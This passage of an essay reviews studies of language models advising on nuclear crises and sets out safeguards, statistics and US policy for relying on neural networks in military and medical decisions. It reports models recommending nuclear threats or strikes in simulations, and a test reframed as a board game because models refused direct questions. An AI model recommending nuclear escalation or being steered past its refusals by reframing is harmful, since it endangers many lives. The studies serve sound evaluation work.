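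An earlier study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, gave language models and national security experts the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. Also in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run several invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in both studies.

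### The same question asked five times

Jensen's team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, published their benchmark in August 2026. They used single questions instead of the long game. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team gave them to eight models, varying which country had to make the decision. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear weapons. The team asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

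The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers that recommended either a threat or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, this happened with 42% of questions. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, a staff that asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation, and a staff that asks five times still has a 33% chance. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution either, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended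 nuclear use most often.

The answers depended on the country too. Across all models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the adviser worked for North Korea and 10% when it worked for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

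Multiple-choice questions also limit what a model can recommend. When the team repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The alternatives they proposed were mostly of a kind that real advisers often suggest, combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a military response in reserve.

### Asking in Japanese

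*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a question affects a model's advice. Nine models advised an imaginary country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest for a resource called oranium. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Alpha was losing badly in one version, level with its opponent in another, and already certain to win in a third. Each model answered each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

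When Alpha was certain to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were evenly matched, the rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. When a launch was the only way to win, Sonnet still launched 90% of the time in Japanese, little different from English. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also more restrained in Japanese when Alpha was already winning, but five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

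Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in, again with Alpha certain to win. These were the launch rates:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 93% | 37% |
| Question in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Adding one instruction to write out all the analysis in English more than doubled the English rate, from 40% to the figure at the top left.

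Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, with its many words for people and things that survived the atomic bombs, steers the model towards writing about human suffering. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 answers that used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The words may reflect the decision instead of causing it, since the model produces both together.

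GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of the 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every condition. In Payne's study it reached 450 or more in all eight games with a deadline but in only one of the six without. In the benchmark it recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Part of the difference arises because a game offers many chances to escalate. A model that chose a nuclear strike in 2% of its turns would choose one at least once in about a quarter of 15-turn games. Most of the rest probably comes from the set-up. In Touchent's test, launching carried no risk, and the question was presented as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A government could not use any of the three figures to predict what the model would recommend in a real crisis.

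### Tendencies without right answers

Launching is always the best move under the rules of Touchent's game. A test that scored models by those rules would mark Sonnet's restraint in Japanese as a mistake, although most people would be horrified by a nuclear attack on a defenceless country that was already losing. Jensen's team avoid this problem by measuring tendencies, such as how often a model recommends a threat and how much the wording matters, rather than scoring answers as right or wrong. Their benchmark therefore can't show whether a given rate of nuclear threats, such as 8% or 23%, is too high or too low.

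They also had no human answers to compare with the models', though they would like to collect some. Such answers would show whether models are bolder than experts, but not which is right, because the experts have never seen a nuclear war either and often disagree.

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains why the difficulty extends to foreign policy in general. Governments hide their intentions, no one can see how rejected policies would have turned out, and leaders pursue several aims at once, so defining success is partly a political choice. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI on foreign policy, though governments may have done more evaluations in secret. Seven of the 12 used games such as *Diplomacy*, and the other five included the studies by Rivera's and Lamparth's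 teams.

Their July 2026 paper proposes dividing the work into smaller tasks and testing those. If a program looks for signs that a crisis is escalating, testers can check whether its evidence exists, how often it raises false alarms and whether it keeps the doubts expressed in its sources. If a program drafts options for a leader, they can check whether any of the options would calm the crisis. Experts would judge what can't be checked directly, and the testers would openly mark some questions as impossible to settle. This is a sensible way to find bad tools, but it doesn't test the choice between, say, a blockade and an air strike.

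In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay says simulations are useful for exploring how a crisis might develop, but not for predicting it. He considers abstract games like Payne's a poor guide to real escalation. His own simulations, which he runs hundreds of times, use more concrete scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and give the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games. In these simulations, countries tend to use nuclear weapons when they are about to lose a regional war, rather than when their survival is at stake. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and decisive victories are rare.

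Keay adds that exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because a model supplied with lessons from war games may repeat what their players believed. Hundreds of runs also show only how often the model produces an outcome, not how often it would happen in a real crisis. A simulation can still be useful if it produces one path to war that the planners had overlooked, which they can then examine themselves.

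### What governments have promised

Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; the other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea. China made its commitment jointly with the United States in November 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks).

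On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI more broadly in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer and says Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

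Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also declared that day that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

These promises are worth having, but they would be hard to verify, and the nuclear ones cover only the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, treats the agreement between the United States and China as only a starting point, since AI is starting to enter command and early-warning systems. Scharre and Depp report that AI in nuclear operations is a low priority for the Pentagon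 for now, well behind its use in planning and intelligence analysis.

However, planning and intelligence analysis also shape what a leader hears in a crisis. Suppose a language model cuts a list of five options to four, dropping a private message to the other side, and a president then has ten minutes to choose. The president would still make the decision, as the seven states have promised, but without knowing that sending the message had been an option.

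## What must be in place before a network is relied on

Having people make the final decision, as some nuclear-armed states have promised, is only one safeguard, and it achieves little if those people can't tell good advice from bad. Seven things should be in place before anyone relies on a network for a serious decision: a clearly limited use, data that match that use, tests against independent ground truth, stated uncertainty, monitoring for distribution shift, a check by something that doesn't share the network's errors, and a fallback. They are listed in order, because each is hard to achieve without the ones before it.

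### From a bounded use to a fallback

Someone first has to write down which decisions the network will inform, and in what conditions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a narrow military tool that works out from an image which areas a sniper could see with demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy". The battle buddy, built on a language model, identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to vehicles. Without those written limits, testers don't know what range of cases to test, and users will try the tool on tasks that nobody has tested.

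Even within one field, the harm an error can do depends heavily on the task given to the network. The National Academies list both displaying current water levels and managing levees among the uses of machine learning in floods. An engineer can question a wrong number on a display, but an error in operating a levee could flood a town. In surgery, machine learning mostly handles separate parts of an operation, such as identifying organs or tracking instruments.

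The training data must then resemble the cases inside the boundary. A program that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston might fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Probasco and her co-authors also note that models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In war, the data may be misleading as well as scarce, because the enemy hides some things and fakes others. A network trained on unsuitable data still produces answers that look as reliable as its good ones.

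Testers need correct answers that don't depend on the network or on people who acted on its output. The first Epic sepsis model looked better than it was partly because its labels came from doctors' actions. Similarly, if an army records everyone it kills as a militant, it can't use those records to find cases where its targeting software misidentified someone. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of battles, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

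The network should also output calibrated probabilities, or abstain as COMPOSER does with unfamiliar patients. Otherwise users can't apply a threshold or tell which cases need a closer look. Some uncertainty will remain however good the network is. After thousands of tosses, an observer can be nearly certain that a coin is fair and still not know how it will land next. Similarly, no amount of data will reveal a move that an enemy commander has not yet decided on.

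Conditions change after a network is tested, so someone has to keep checking its performance. Detecting a concept shift requires new cases whose right answers are known, and these may arrive slowly. If a network's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a monitor needs about 900 checked cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A hospital that checks 100 cases a week would have enough in nine weeks, while an army that established the truth about ten strikes a year would need 90 years.

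The next safeguard is a checker that tends to make different mistakes from the network. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases. A checker that learned from different data might miss 5% of those errors, or 50. If the checker learned from the same data and shares half of the network's mistakes, it misses those 500 plus 5% of the other 500, for a total of 525. Both arrangements would be described as "independent review", but the second lets through more than ten times as many errors.

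Finally, people need a way to carry on when the network abstains or fails. A hospital can go back to ordinary care, but an aircraft's crew must take over in flight, without time to consult a manual. The fallback also needs enough capacity. If a network abstains on 200 messages a day and staff can read only 50, 150 go unread. A supplier can also cause a failure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A contract won't help during a technical fault, so staff still have to practise working without the system.

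### How many flawless trials are enough

A network that has never failed in testing may still fail often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A network with a higher failure rate than the bound would probably have failed at least once during the trials.

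| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Twenty flawless trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, or one in seven. Safety pilots never had to take over during the X-62A's 21 test flights, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 13%. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

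Even an error rate of one in a million decisions may be too high, because a program that makes one decision a second makes a million in under 12 days. Mid-air collisions currently occur about once per 650 million flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through flight tests alone would take nearly two billion hours without a collision, or about 650 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Engineers therefore use simulation and formal verification, although both rest on assumptions that flight tests do not need.

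The trials also have to be independent. A sepsis program that scores one patient correctly every hour for two days has passed closer to one trial than 48, because the scores all depend on the same illness. Changing the software can also make earlier trials irrelevant, since the new version may fail where the old one didn't. Nobody can tell which trials still apply without a record of the versions used. The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted programming, which took effect on September 8, 2026, require teams to record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

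Trials run in the wrong conditions don't support the bound, because the formula assumes that p is the same in testing and in use. Suppose a landing system never fails in clear weather but fails 10% of the time in fog. After 3,000 landings in clear weather without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If a fifth of real landings are in fog, the true failure rate is 2%, or 20 times the bound. Another million landings in clear weather would lower the bound further, but the true rate would still be 2%.

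An opponent makes this worse by choosing the conditions. If an enemy learns about the fog and attacks only then, the relevant failure rate is 10%, not the average of 2%. The same problem occurred without an enemy when the racing drone lost on a slightly altered track, and the National Academies describe similar results from car racing games. Testers should therefore calculate a separate bound for each important condition. To show a failure rate below 1% in fog, they need about 300 flawless landings in fog.

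### When a human reviewer helps

Many organisations rely on a person to catch whatever the tests missed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options.

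The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding them made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
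| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. A little algebra shows why that matters. Let e be the share of the network's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

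e × d > (1 − e) × w

Suppose the network is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases and the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the right answers, which adds 98 errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of the network's errors leaves 138 errors in total. A reviewer who catches only 10% leaves 278, more than the 200 there would be without a reviewer. If the network improves until it is wrong in only ten cases, even a reviewer who catches all ten raises the total to about 100 by wrongly changing 1% of the right answers.

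During catapult launches from US Navy aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because, according to Perry World House, a crash is more likely if they correct the launch manually than if they leave it to the flight computer. The computer isn't a neural network. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft.

However, counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the reviewer can only cancel strikes, and hitting the wrong person is 50 times as bad as cancelling a justified strike. The reviewer who catches only 10% of errors then stops 20 wrong strikes and cancels 98 justified ones, preventing 1,000 units of harm and causing 98. A weak reviewer can therefore be worth having where the action is irreversible, even if the share of correct decisions falls. This benefit disappears if commanders approve more doubtful targets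 because they expect the reviewer to stop the bad ones.

The meta-analysis has other limits. Its experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's language models, and their results varied enormously. Comparing a person and AI working together with whichever does better alone is also a slightly harsh test, because luck affects which one scores higher in a given experiment. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, though, human reviewers probably lower accuracy more often now.

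Reviewers often miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, whose software was not a neural network, were involved in two accidents that killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and the units habitually left the system on its automatic settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines air defence accidents alongside cases involving Tesla cars and airliners, and warns that the bias can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

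Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. Most then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were randomly right or wrong. People with the least background in AI switched their answer 20% of the time after advice from the AI. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

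The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people too confident in it. That may be so, but they measured switching after both good and bad advice, so a higher rate isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants averaged only 2.65 aircraft right out of five, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. It is more worrying that they paid so little attention to the adviser's quality. Telling them that the AI had undergone extensive testing, rather than that testing was still going on, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

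People can also trust AI too little and still make less effort when they use it. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but they also worked less hard when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people along with its prediction.

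This policy puts people's time where it helps most, but it relies on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong. The chatbot that produced the false report about the Chinese ship may have given no sign of uncertainty, and the policy would then have passed the report on without human review. Automating the cases where the AI is confident is better suited to fact-checking, where an editor can correct a mistake the next day, than to boarding a ship.

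Reviewers are most likely to catch errors when they have evidence that the network did not supply and enough time to examine it. They must also be free to say no without justifying every delay. An officer who has 20 seconds and sees only the program's summary adds almost no protection. An organisation can measure how well review works by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many its reviewers find. The 3/n rule applies here too, so a reviewer who finds all 20 planted errors may still miss up to 14% of such errors.

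### Adding explicit rules

Another kind of check is a set of hand-written rules. The network proposes actions, and an ordinary program blocks any that break a rule. Combinations of networks and rules are often called hybrid systems.

For example, a drone might have to stay inside a boundary. It never flies faster than 20 metres a second, it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the rule program checks its position once a second. At top speed, it needs v²/2a = 40 metres to stop, and it can cover another 20 metres before the next check. If the program brakes whenever the boundary is 60 metres away or less, the drone stays inside, however bad the network's proposals are. Engineers have to trust only the brakes, the position reading and a short program, which is far easier to verify than a network.

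Research supports checking or correcting a network's output where people can state exactly what counts as right. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs, whichever model wrote them. In aircraft collision avoidance, adding a table of corrections to a network made its advice match the original lookup table at every point on the grid. A planning program can discard any proposed air strike for which the aircraft lack fuel.

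The rules protect only against the failures they cover. The software that chose infrared weapons for cloudy weather had no weather variables, so no rule about cloud could have worked. Adding rules can also have side effects that are hard to predict, as the engineers of TCAS found. And in some situations, such as meeting a faster aircraft whose pilot is trying to cause a collision, there is no safe action for a rule to enforce.

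Rules can also depend on the network they are supposed to check. To follow the rule "Never attack a hospital", a program has to recognise hospitals. If it relies on a network's map that misses 5% of hospitals, the rule won't protect those hospitals. The system would need a separate source, such as a list from an aid organisation. Nobody can write a rule that gives the right answer about a suspected militant or a nuclear threat, so a hybrid system would still depend on the network or a person for the hardest part. Rules could limit the damage, for example by blocking any strike that a second source hasn't confirmed.

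### What American rules cover

The National Academies' report is a research agenda and cannot bind anyone who uses a network. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wrote its 2025 framework for commanders. The framework covers the scope of a decision support system, the data behind it, and how people and software work together. CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and circumstances in which staff may use a system. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass exams, that units renew their certification regularly, and that an officer in each unit record errors as the services already record accidents.

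These proposals treat the software and its users as one system. This is sensible because the same program may be safe with a trained crew and dangerous with a tired or untrained one. A weakness of the framework is that its main recommendations don't include a sufficient number of trials or an acceptable failure rate.

The Pentagon's main binding policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires rigorous verification, realistic testing, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term, so the required level varies with the weapon and the situation, and a person need not approve every shot.

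The directive covers only weapon systems. It doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a headquarters, such as the kind that planned air strikes in the DASH experiments, or a chatbot that drafts intelligence. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That would close an important gap, because a wrong recommendation can kill people even when the missile works correctly.

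On June 5, 2026, NSPM-11 required the directive to be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The January 2023 requirements apply until the Pentagon publishes a replacement. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid update might cut testing short and reduce commanders' ability to use their judgement. A Senate committee has endorsed a bill that would write the directive's phrase about human judgement into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports.

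NSPM-11 directs agencies to remove barriers to rapid use and to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires testing, and defines a robust system as one that keeps performing in varied circumstances, including some it wasn't intended for. The memorandum doesn't specify what an agency should do when a model is ready but its tests are not.

The Pentagon's strategy favours speed. In a January 2026 memo it called for an "AI-first" force, and in a speech that month Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions.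 If such systems come into use, that person would mostly be watching for errors, a task that automation bias undermines.

The Pentagon has not always followed its earlier, more cautious guidelines. For an audit published in October, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after its release (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The division that teaches staff about the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had only three in February.

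Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, and some were at an early stage. The principles are a memo rather than an order. But without monitoring, the people running a project have no way to notice distribution shift, and monitoring is difficult to add later if nobody has arranged to collect the correct answers to compare with the network's outputs.

### The cost of waiting

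The argument for speed is serious, because patients can also die as a result of delay. If San Diego's sepsis alerts saved between nine and 22 patients in 145 days, delaying them by a year would have led to roughly 23 to 55 more deaths in two emergency departments. People who argue for more testing often leave out such deaths because nobody can identify the patients.

In a memo of September 28, 2026, Hegseth applied the argument to defences against drones, whether or not they use AI. Commanders must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials can give temporary approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. They must also reuse relevant test results, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace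 Sovereignty*, and the services may repeat a safety review only if a material change creates a new risk. Reusing results avoids waste as long as the conditions match, but results from an empty desert are weak evidence about a base beside a busy airport.

Whether to wait depends largely on how soon any harm would be noticed. Suppose a new network has an 80% chance of saving ten lives a month and a 20% chance of causing 30 deaths a month. Using it immediately would save an average of two lives a month, or 24 in a year. If a three-month test could show which kind of network it was, a network that worked could still be used for the other nine months, and one that didn't would never be used. Testing first is much better, because it would save an average of 72 lives in the year.

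Now suppose that the organisation would discover within a month of use if the network was harmful, and would then switch it off. Starting at once saves an average of 90 lives in the year, which is better than waiting for the test. A weather service or a hospital with good records may be in this position, especially if it starts in a few randomly chosen places and compares them with the rest.

An army that uses a network to identify militants usually can't tell whether the network is harmful, because it rarely learns which of the people it killed were civilians. It could use a harmful network for a year without finding out. The army can shorten that delay by testing the network on old cases whose facts it has established independently, or by having it score new cases without showing the scores to anyone who can order a strike.
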